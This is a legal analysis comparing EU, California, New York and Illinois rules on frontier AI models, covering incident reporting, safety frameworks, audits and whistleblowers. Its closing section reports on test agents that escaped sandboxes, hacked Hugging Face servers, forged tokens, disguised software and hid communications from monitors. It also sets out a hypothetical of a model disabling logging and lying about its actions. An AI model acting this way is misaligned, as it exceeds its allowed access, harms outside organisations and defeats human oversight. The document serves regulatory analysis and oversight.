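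One of the Code's two exceptions covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the reference model. The reference model must have gone through the full process or been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, and the company must have no reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable. The new model must not raise materially different risk scenarios or score higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't add materially to the risk. This exception suits a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model, but a new flagship will usually score too high to qualify.

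The other exception applies when a company can't find qualified evaluators. It must start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and contact suitable candidates promptly. If the search fails, the company can release the model without an outside evaluation, but it must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The company makes that judgement itself, so a shortage of evaluators could weaken the requirement considerably. The company must justify its use of either exception in its Model Report.

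After release, the company must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. The company can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it usually can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

### How quickly a company must report an incident

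The Code replaces the Act's "without undue delay" with fixed periods, which differ by type of harm. Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

| Harm that the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
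| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company must report harm even when it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused it. For example, if police told a company that a man who died had been following medical advice from its chatbot, the company would probably have ten days to send a first report, even if it doubted that the advice had killed him.

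The first report covers the basic facts, including the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. A full analysis of the cause can follow. The company sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. According to Samwald and colleagues, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A near miss, in which harm could have happened but didn't, does not require its own report, but it can oblige the company to revise its safety framework or Model Report.

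### One model, from training to six months after release

Suppose an American company that has signed the Code starts training its first model above the EU threshold on 1 March 2027 and decides the size of the run that day. It releases the model in Europe on 1 September. In November it learns that intruders have copied the model's parameters. In the table, the company meets each deadline on the last permitted day.

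| Date | What the company does | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2027 | Notifies the Commission that the model will exceed 10^25 FLOP | Commission |
| 12 April | Gives final internal approval to its safety framework | Company management |
| 19 April | Sends the unredacted framework | AI Office |
| April to August | Runs quick tests at the points set in the framework | Company staff |
| June to August | Seeks outside evaluators and completes the full risk assessment | Company staff and evaluators |
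| 1 September | Releases the model and submits the Model Report | AI Office |
| 1 September | Supplies information for companies that will build on the model | Those companies |
| 1 September | Publishes the summary of training content | Everyone |
| 8 November | Learns of the theft | Company staff |
| 13 November | Sends the first incident report | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
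| 11 December | Sends an update, because the incident is unresolved | The same authorities |
| 20 December | Resolves the incident | Company staff |
| 18 February 2028 | Sends the final incident report | The same authorities |
| 1 March 2028 | Submits an updated Model Report | AI Office |

The AI Office knows about the model five and a half months before the public does, but until 1 September the company only has to give it the notification and the safety framework, which describes procedures rather than this model's test results. If the company delays its report, officials would get its reasons for release on 1 September but might not see all the results until 22 September. They could still act against the model, but only once people in Europe were using it. The Commission encourages informal cooperation during training, which could let officials learn more about the model earlier if the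 company agrees.

The March 2028 update is required only if the model is still among the company's most capable on the market. The company could skip it if the model's abilities and behaviour hadn't changed, or if it planned to release a more capable model in less than a month. The theft would probably force an earlier update anyway, because a thief can remove safeguards the company relied on when it judged the risk acceptable. If the company wanted to let the model operate users' computers from January, and this changed what the model could do, it would have to reassess the risks and finish an updated report before offering the feature.

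The technical documentation that Article 53 requires stays with the company unless an authority asks for it. Signatories keep their documentation on a model with systemic risk for at least ten years after release, and incident records for at least five years.

### What signing the Code changes

A company that signs the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55. The European Commission also promised to treat companies that couldn't follow the whole Code immediately as acting in good faith, and to focus on technical discussions in the first year, which ended in August 2026.

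Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would have more legal weight because, under Article 53, a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. Providers can rely on codes of practice until such a standard appears.

Meta refused to sign the Code, so it has to show the Commission that its own means of compliance are adequate. It could submit its safety framework and test results, but it would have to justify each method, whereas a signatory could refer to the Code. An analysis by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Officials will therefore probably compare a non-signer's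 methods with that chapter.

The Code binds a company only through the Act, because the Commission can penalise a breach of the Act but not a breach of the Code as such. If a signatory reports stolen parameters after eight days instead of five, it has broken its commitment, but the Commission would have to show that eight days was an "undue delay" under Article 55. The Code's five-day deadline would be good evidence of what a company can reasonably manage. A non-signatory that waited eight days would face the same legal question, and the Commission could use the same evidence. A signatory that met the five-day deadline might still have broken the law if it had all the facts on the first day and waited until the fifth.

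The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act kept this arrangement. The new version of Article 56(6), published on EUR-Lex, requires the Commission to assess whether codes cover the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and to publish the result. The paragraph doesn't let the Commission impose a code on companies that haven't signed it. The Commission will consider updating the Code at least every two years. If there were an imminent threat of large-scale irreversible harm, it would consider a faster update, which would need the signatories' agreement.

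### What the drafters argued about

The drafters published three versions of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, before the final text of 10 July 2025 (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #26*, 2025). Working group members and observers could comment on the third draft through a survey until 30 March (Digital Watch, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

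One dispute was over how precisely the Code should prescribe what companies do. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators (measurable targets) and said not to expect any in the final version. It strengthened the reporting commitments instead. A target such as a minimum number of testing hours would have been easy to check, but it could have become outdated within months. Without targets, the AI Office has to judge whether a company's reasoning is sound, which takes more time and expertise.

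The third draft had 16 commitments for systemic-risk models, and the final text has ten. The final version isn't necessarily less demanding, because a single commitment can require a lot of work. The commitment on risk analysis, for example, covers gathering information, testing, modelling, estimating and monitoring after release.

Seven members of the European Parliament who had led negotiations on the AI Act for their committees or party groups wrote to Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen about the third draft of the Code of Practice. According to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they objected that assessing and reducing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary".

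The final text partly meets their objection. Every signatory must consider risks to fundamental rights when it draws up its list of risks, and its Model Report must describe how it did so. A breach of EU duties that protect those rights also counts as a serious incident, with a 15-day reporting deadline. But risks to fundamental rights are not among the four risks that every signatory must assess in full. One of the four, harmful manipulation, partly covers them, since the Code mentions its effects on rights and democratic processes, but discrimination and privacy are only examples to consider.

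A company can therefore list discrimination as a possible risk, decide that it isn't systemic and do no further testing for it. The Act's definition makes that conclusion fairly easy to defend, because a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and older, weaker systems also discriminate. The AI Office could disagree after reading the Model Report, but it would then have to argue that a more capable model changes the nature of the problem or spreads it in a way that earlier systems could not.

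## What California, New York and Illinois require

The state laws require a large frontier developer to describe how it handles severe risks, do what it described, and report certain incidents to the state. They contain no general duty to reduce risk like the one in Article 55 of the AI Act.

California adopted its disclosure law, SB 53, after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required third-party audits and made companies liable for uses of their models. Technology companies had opposed SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote that bill, then tailored SB 53 to win Newsom's support, according to Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025). SB 53 took key elements from a California expert working group's report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The legislature wrote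 in its findings that it intended "to create more transparency". The veto probably shaped the laws in New York and Illinois too, because New York later replaced much of its own act with California's text and Illinois built on the same model.

### Which harms count

All three laws treat a risk as catastrophic only if it involves mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage and the model plays one of three roles in the incident. The model must give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight and carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

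The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that people can already find elsewhere in a similar form. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage.

These harms overlap with three of the four risks that every signatory of the EU Code must assess. The state laws have no counterpart to the fourth, harmful manipulation, and their cyber category is narrower than the Code's. A signatory would have to consider the earlier example of criminals who use a model to find a flaw in hospital software. Under state law, that example might not qualify as a catastrophic risk, however many patients died, because the criminals directed the attack themselves.

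### The published safety framework

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a large frontier developer's framework must address. Under several of them, the developer must explain how it sets and tests the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies once a model reaches them, and how it uses outside parties to check the risk and the safeguards. It must also explain how it reviews the results before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company.

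Other subjects include the company's governance, its response to incidents and its protection of unreleased model parameters against theft. Another is the risk from using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must also describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice.

The Code goes into far more detail on most of these points. It requires a safety margin around each threshold, a forecast of when the company will reach the next risk tier, and testers who match the skill of likely attackers. SB 53 requires none of these. Under SB 53, a company must describe how it "approaches" each subject, and a paragraph on each might be enough. New York's amended act requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten subjects, which gives the state a better argument against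 a vague framework.

The company must publish the framework on its website and review it at least once a year. It can remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

### How a company's own promises bind it

SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, makes a company's published framework legally binding by requiring the company to comply with it and penalizing failure to do so.

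Suppose a company states in its framework that it will release a model above its biological-weapons threshold only after outside testers have tried and failed to break the safeguards. It then releases such a model while the testers are still working. SB 53 does not require anyone to hire outside testers, but the company has still broken the law by not following its own framework.

If the company had written in its framework that it "may consult outside testers where appropriate", the same release would have been lawful. SB 53 therefore gives a company's lawyers a reason to replace firm commitments with flexible ones. Publication partly counteracts this, because journalists, customers and researchers can compare companies' frameworks and notice when a company drops a promise.

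SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish a changed framework but does not settle whether the old or the new version applies in the meantime. Suppose a company deletes its promise about outside testers on 1 June, releases a model on 3 June and publishes the change on 30 June. The company could argue that it complied with the framework in force on the day of release. The attorney general could answer that the company had to comply with the published version, which still contained the promise. A court would have to decide which version counts.

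The state could also act under the ban on false statements. The ban covers a large developer's statements about its compliance, and statements by a frontier developer of any size about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. If the company in the example announced on 3 June that it had followed its published framework, that claim could be a separate violation. The company would have difficulty using the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, because it knew about the change.

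SB 53 creates no inspectors, so the state's evidence in either case would have to come largely from what the company publishes and what its employees disclose.

### What a developer publishes at release

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it makes a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing one, available to others. The report gives the developer's website and a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

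A large frontier developer must add summaries of four things:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- the other steps it took to follow its framework

A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. It can also put all the information in a system card, the document many developers already use to describe a new model and its test results.

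The public is likely to learn more from an American transparency report than from the EU process, where the detailed Model Report goes to the AI Office. State officials learn less at release than the AI Office does, because they receive no fuller version of the transparency report.

### When a developer must report an incident

California's developers report to the Office of Emergency Services, the agency that coordinates the state's response to disasters. Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

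- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

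The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If it finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. It can file an amended report later. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office.

The incidents that the states require developers to report are much rarer than the serious incidents in the EU Code. A Code signatory would probably have ten days to report the death of the man who followed a chatbot's medical advice. SB 53 would probably not require a report at all, because nobody stole the model, the developer still controlled it, and one death is far below the catastrophic threshold. A signatory must also report the theft of a model's parameters within five days, whatever the thieves do next. The states require a report of the theft only if someone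 is hurt, by which time the thieves may have had the model for months.

The fourth event on California's list, by contrast, may require a report where the Code does not. Suppose that during ordinary internal work, a model disables the software that records its actions and then gives its developer a false account of what it did, but nobody is harmed. Under the Code this might be a near miss, which needs no incident report of its own. Under SB 53 the developer would have to report it if the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer makes that judgement first, so a company could avoid reporting by concluding that the increase was small.

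The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state can pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual account of the incidents it has reviewed, without identifying the companies.

If federal incident-reporting rules become at least as strict as California's, the state's Office of Emergency Services can designate them under SB 53. A developer that chooses to follow the designated rules meets the state's reporting duty, but it violates SB 53 if it then breaks them. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, which could matter for models that the military or intelligence services use.

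### Summaries of internal risk

Large frontier developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months. In California, a company can set another reasonable schedule by notifying the office in writing. In New York and Illinois, the state must agree to a different schedule.

All three states keep the summaries confidential. The duty to submit them covers "any assessment" of internal risk, but SB 53 doesn't say how often a company must carry one out. The company's framework partly fills this gap because it must describe how the company assesses and manages those risks. A company that commits to monthly assessments in its framework and then skips two has broken the law, even if it submits its next summary on time.

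### Protection for employees who speak up

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that a frontier developer has violated the act, or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public, they may report it to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. The developer may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it, and it must tell them about their rights.

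Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous disclosures. Anyone who uses it gets a monthly update on the investigation. Officers and directors, except any who are accused, receive the disclosures and the company's responses at least quarterly.

The rules on proof favour the employee. Suppose a safety tester reports a skipped evaluation to the attorney general and is then dismissed. She has to show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in her dismissal. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees.

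These protections apply to a small group, so a salesperson who hears about the skipped evaluation has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact. The act also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists.

### What New York kept and dropped

The 2026 amendments repealed the RAISE Act's original article and replaced it with a new one, as set out in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the Assembly version of the amending bill. The new article's rules on the framework, transparency report, internal-use summaries and false statements are nearly identical to California's.

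The RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was close to a duty to mitigate, and its removal was the largest loss in the amended act. The amended act also lacks the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), an analysis by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Employees in New York therefore depend on the state's general employment law.

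New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. The period starts when a frontier developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company can't delay its report until it finishes an internal investigation. If a developer learned on a Monday morning that a stolen model had helped injure someone, its New York report would be due by Thursday morning, while California would allow 15 days. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, treats the deadline as a marked departure from California's law. A company with duties in both states will probably prepare one report and meet the shorter deadline.

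The amended act also requires large frontier developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in New York. The disclosure statement they file names the company, its addresses and three contacts for officials. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, and everyone who did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more, and often has none. Companies renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a frontier model changes owner or the information changes materially.

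The office inside the Department of Financial Services receives the statements, incident reports and internal-use summaries, and publishes a list of registered companies. According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*, the office will also decide which federal rules companies can follow instead of New York's incident reporting rules. A company that uses this option must send New York a copy of every incident report it files with federal authorities.

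New York's office can also write rules, whereas California's Office of Emergency Services can designate federal reporting rules but has no general power to add to SB 53. The New York office may consider further reporting and publication duties if they would help safety and transparency. The act mentions information after an incident, plans for sharing information, and copies of the companies' frameworks, so New York could require a follow-up report on the cause of an incident without new legislation. Because the power covers reporting and publication, it would be a weak basis for restoring the ban on dangerous releases.

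### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois adopted California's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and false statements. It also adopted New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports and its registration requirement, but registration lasts one year instead of two. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the disclosure statement and whistleblower duties apply from 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028. The enacted text sets no later date for incident reports or transparency reports, which suggests that they also start in 2027. The later start of the framework duty matters little for a company that already has to publish a framework in California.

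Illinois's audit requirement is new, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) reports that advocates also sought audits in those two states, but the provisions did not make it into law.

A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result. The company has to show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including the unredacted versions of documents it has published. To protect its secrets, it can require the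 auditor to read them on its premises without copying them.

The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the section of the act that covers the framework, the transparency reports and the internal-use summaries. If a company promises in its framework to run a cyberattack evaluation before every release, and it released four models during the year, the auditor would look for records of four evaluations. If one were missing, the auditor would report it, explain the company's reasons and recommend how to prevent a repeat. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority.

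The auditor does not have to test the models or decide whether the company's thresholds make sense, so a company that carefully follows a permissive framework should pass. The EU Code's outside evaluators, by contrast, test the model but have no duty to check whether the company kept all its promises. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), calls the change a move from transparency to verification, which is accurate if "verification" refers to the company's conduct and not to the safety of its models.

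Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the company can still redact it. The public version could therefore obscure a violation that the audit found, although the company must describe the kind of material it removed. The company must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

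Illinois also has the broadest protection for employees. It repeats California's rules for safety staff and adds its emergency agency to the authorities they can approach. In the enacted text from the Illinois General Assembly, a separate amendment to the state's Whistleblower Act protects any employee, not just safety staff, who discloses a violation of SB 315 in good faith, and it doesn't specify whom they must tell.

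### California's new rules for auditors

California has begun to regulate auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire them. Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency must publish criteria by 2028 for designating independent verification organisations, which assess the risks of AI systems. Developers need not use one, according to a clause reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). In a lawsuit over harm, a court can treat an audit that follows the new standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors and, from January 2029, bars unregistered auditors from offering or conducting the AI audits it covers, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The law also forbids auditors from seeking a job with a company while they are auditing it.

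### The four laws side by side

The table compares the duties of the largest developers. The EU column combines the AI Act with the voluntary Code, which supplies most of the detail.

| Duty | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Code signatories write one and send it to the AI Office | Publish and follow one | Publish and follow one, "in detail" | Publish and follow one from 2028 |
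| Mitigation | Must reduce systemic risks | Only what the company's framework promises | Only what the company's framework promises | Only what the company's framework promises |
| Outside evaluation | Code signatories have outsiders test the model, with two exceptions | Explain any use of outsiders | Explain any use of outsiders | Annual compliance audit from 2028 |
| Incident deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger |
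| Internal use | No regular summary | Summary every three months, or on the company's schedule | Summary every three months, or on an agreed schedule | Summary every three months, or on an agreed schedule |
| Whistleblowers | General EU directive covers breaches of the Act | Safety staff; anonymous channel | No provision in the act | Safety staff, anonymous channel and wider protection for other employees |
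| Publicity | Summary of training content; safety summary only where necessary | Framework and transparency report | Framework and transparency report | Framework, transparency report and redacted audit |

The EU requires more than the states do when the danger comes from the model itself. A provider must reduce systemic risk whatever its own policy says, and the Commission can challenge safeguards that a state attorney general would have to accept. The AI Office also gets the company's framework and test results without a public records request or a lawsuit.

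The states require companies to publish more than the Code does. A European citizen who wants to know how an American company decides whether a model is too dangerous to release will probably learn it from the framework that California requires the company to publish. The states also receive regular summaries about models in internal use, and from 2028 an auditor will check the company's compliance every year. New York and Illinois set shorter deadlines for reporting incidents than the Code does, except for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

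Whistleblower protection is harder to compare because EU member states apply the EU's whistleblower directive through their own laws. Article 87 of the AI Act extends that directive to people who report breaches of the Act. An engineer in San Francisco would probably find California's law far easier to use against her employer.

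## Whether the rules reach unreleased models and internal testing

The EU's Model Report and the states' transparency reports are due when a company releases a model. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and OpenAI had never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. Whether a regulator had a right to hear about those tests depends on how much of a developer's internal research each law covers.

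### The OpenAI incident

OpenAI's technical report describes testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model finds and exploits security flaws. The models ran as agents, which carry out long tasks with little human direction. OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity so that the results would show the models' full ability, and it confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet.

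On 8 July agents began exploiting a flaw in Artifactory, the service that supplied them with software packages, and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, might hold solutions to their test tasks. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of its production servers, taken credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents in separate test runs helped one another through a message board they had improvised inside Artifactory.

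OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, found evidence of a link to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July. It had missed earlier signs. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July responders took a copy of Artifactory offline after finding that agents had gained administrator rights over it. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, the day before agents reached the internet.

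An internal research model that only a few OpenAI staff used did most of the work. The other model involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that ran in the test with fewer safeguards than the version customers use. One GPT-5.6 agent made a Hugging Face server run its code and hand over temporary credentials, and another copied part of a private dataset into a public one.

OpenAI first called the research model "pre-release", as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported, but the technical report describes a prototype "not intended for release". If a model is on its way to customers, a regulator can argue that some AI Act duties begin before release, because the Act will eventually cover it. That argument is harder to make about a model that will never have customers.

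### The Anthropic incidents

Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered the production systems of other organisations, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. KultureGeek reports that a configuration error at Irregular, an outside testing partner, gave Claude real internet access in what should have been a simulated network. The models got in through weak passwords and services that required no login.

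Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Anthropic has released the first two, but it published the system card for Mythos 5 in June 2026, and the misconfigured tests dated back to April. A model might therefore have entered a company's systems before its release and been on the market by the time Anthropic discovered the breach.

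### The research exemption

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it is placed on the market or put into service, as quoted in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* also lists research, development and prototyping before release as exempt.

Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the attack probably falls outside the EU AI Act's reporting rules. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models on the market to report serious incidents, but OpenAI was testing internally and the main model was unreleased. He thinks the gap is structural, because companies run their most demanding tests before release. He contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on certified ones.

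A second exemption, in Article 2(6), covers models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* reads this exemption narrowly. OpenAI could try to claim it for a model used only in internal research, but the Commission could respond that research at a company that sells AI models is rarely purely scientific.

### The Commission's reading

In Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), an anonymous Commission official accepted part of the exemption, saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase." According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the interview, the official added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes its testing environment and affects the EU market, "as was the case for Hugging Face". Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack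 also affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing, and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping during tests. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an escaped agent into service.

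Scannell's argument fits the wording of the Act better, because breaking into Hugging Face is not a commercial offer of the model. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes an impact on the EU market, but such an impact isn't one of the events that end the research exemption. The virus comparison explains why a regulator would want authority over an escape, but it doesn't give the regulator that authority.

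Hardwareluxx points out that the exemption does not cover testing under real-world conditions. The agents did act in the real world, but this exception seems to be written for trials planned to take place outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had planned to keep its test inside.

### Duties during development

The Commission can make a better argument from Article 55, whose duty to reduce systemic risks extends to risks from developing a model. That reference would have little purpose if development were wholly outside the Act. The preamble also supports the Commission, since Recital 110 states that systemic risks can arise along a model's entire lifecycle. In a 2025 consultation text published by Open Future (2025), the Commission described the Article 55 duties as running "throughout the lifecycle of the model". According to PPC Land, the Commission's guidelines treat that lifecycle as beginning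 with the large pre-training run.

A company could reply that the lifecycle duties cover only models that reach the market. The same guidelines require documentation "for each model placed on the market" and then throughout its lifecycle. On this view, a provider must account for risks that arose while it was building a model it later released, but has no duties for one that stays in the laboratory. This reading reconciles Article 55 with the exemption fairly well, and it would leave OpenAI's research model outside the Act.

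GPT-5.6 Sol is harder for OpenAI to exclude because the Article 2(8) exemption covers only testing before a model reaches the market. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe in early July, the exemption would not cover the part of the evaluation that tested it. The Act's duties attach to models, and filters are safeguards added around a model, which weakens any argument by OpenAI that the unfiltered test version was a different product. The EU Code also calls for testing the version with the fewest safeguards.

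If Anthropic's Opus 4.7 was already on the market when it entered one of the three organisations' systems, the exemption would not cover that test. An intrusion by Anthropic's internal model raises the same question as OpenAI's research model.

According to unnamed people cited by Bloomberg, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, so the Commission may not need to treat the hacks themselves as violations. It could then ask whether OpenAI, as the provider of a model on the European market, had properly assessed what that model could do without close enough monitoring. The missed alerts of June and July would be useful evidence.

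The Commission has asked both companies for information about the incidents and, according to Bloomberg, is planning formal proceedings. A decision may eventually settle whether the rules cover unreleased models and internal testing. One difficulty is that the attack on Hugging Face came before the Commission's enforcement powers began (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

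### Whether the companies had to tell the AI Office

OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the Commission before they disclosed the incidents publicly. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said that companies always have to report such incidents and that these two did. She also complained that the AI Office lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

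A company unsure whether the law requires it to report an incident can safely report anyway, since a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Filing a report therefore does not prove that the law required one. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* covers another OpenAI incident, and nobody has explained which obligation that report was meant to meet.

If the Act did apply and the attack counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code's five-day reporting period would have run from 20 July, when OpenAI found the evidence, to 25 July. OpenAI's briefing before the 21 July announcement would have met that deadline if a briefing counts as a report.

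### Internal use in the EU

Companies also use unreleased models for purposes other than testing. An American developer might build one into a programming assistant solely for its own engineers, some of whom work in Dublin. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* argues that a general-purpose model comes under the Act once a company integrates it into an AI system that someone puts into service, even if only the company's own staff use that system. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, adds that the Act can also apply when staff in Europe use the output of an internal system running abroad.

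The main obstacle to this reading is Recital 97, which exempts purely internal processes unless they are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. The developer could call its assistant purely internal. The AI Office could reply that the assistant is essential to the company's commercial software because engineers use it to write that software. A recital guides interpretation but is not binding on its own, and no court has ruled on the question.

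### The Hugging Face attack under SB 53

California's law has no counterpart to Article 2(8). It applies from the training run onward, so OpenAI can't rely on the research model being unreleased. The difficulty is the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, apply that definition to the Hugging Face attack. Three of the definition's four categories require a kind of actual harm that the attack did not cause. The fourth, deception of the developer, counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

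Arnold and Llerena were unsure about deception, because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The technical report has since described conduct that a prosecutor could call deception aimed at OpenAI's controls. Agents forged an administrator's access token and stored their own software under the name of a trusted package. After OpenAI shut down the first message board, they built another by writing notes into folder names. OpenAI could answer that the agents were deceiving software, not people. Küsters' account of the company's conference presentation gives this some support, since he reports that concealment was not the main problem.

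The carve-out for evaluations applies only when the evaluation was designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking skill on set tasks in a closed environment, and OpenAI did not intend to test whether its agents would subvert the company's controls. Arnold and Llerena therefore think the carve-out arguably does not apply.

They consider catastrophic risk the hardest condition to satisfy, since the attack did limited financial damage and fell far short of the mass harm the statute describes. The state could respond that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, which is what happened here on a smaller scale. Still, the condition depends on the increase in risk, and a company can always argue that each new model adds only a little. OpenAI probably did not have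 to report the attack. If it did, the report was due to the Office of Emergency Services by 4 August, 15 days after 20 July, and would have needed little more than the date and a short summary.

The Anthropic intrusions fit the definition less well. Claude had internet access because someone had misconfigured the test, so it had no control to subvert. Using a weak password on another company's server also does not deceive Anthropic.

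### SB 53's rules on internal use

SB 53 may cover the incidents because a large frontier developer must follow what its safety framework says about internal use, whether or not harm results. If OpenAI's framework had promised to halt any evaluation in which agents gained administrator rights over company systems, resuming the tests on 7 July, two days after such a discovery, might have been a violation, even though nobody had to report an incident.

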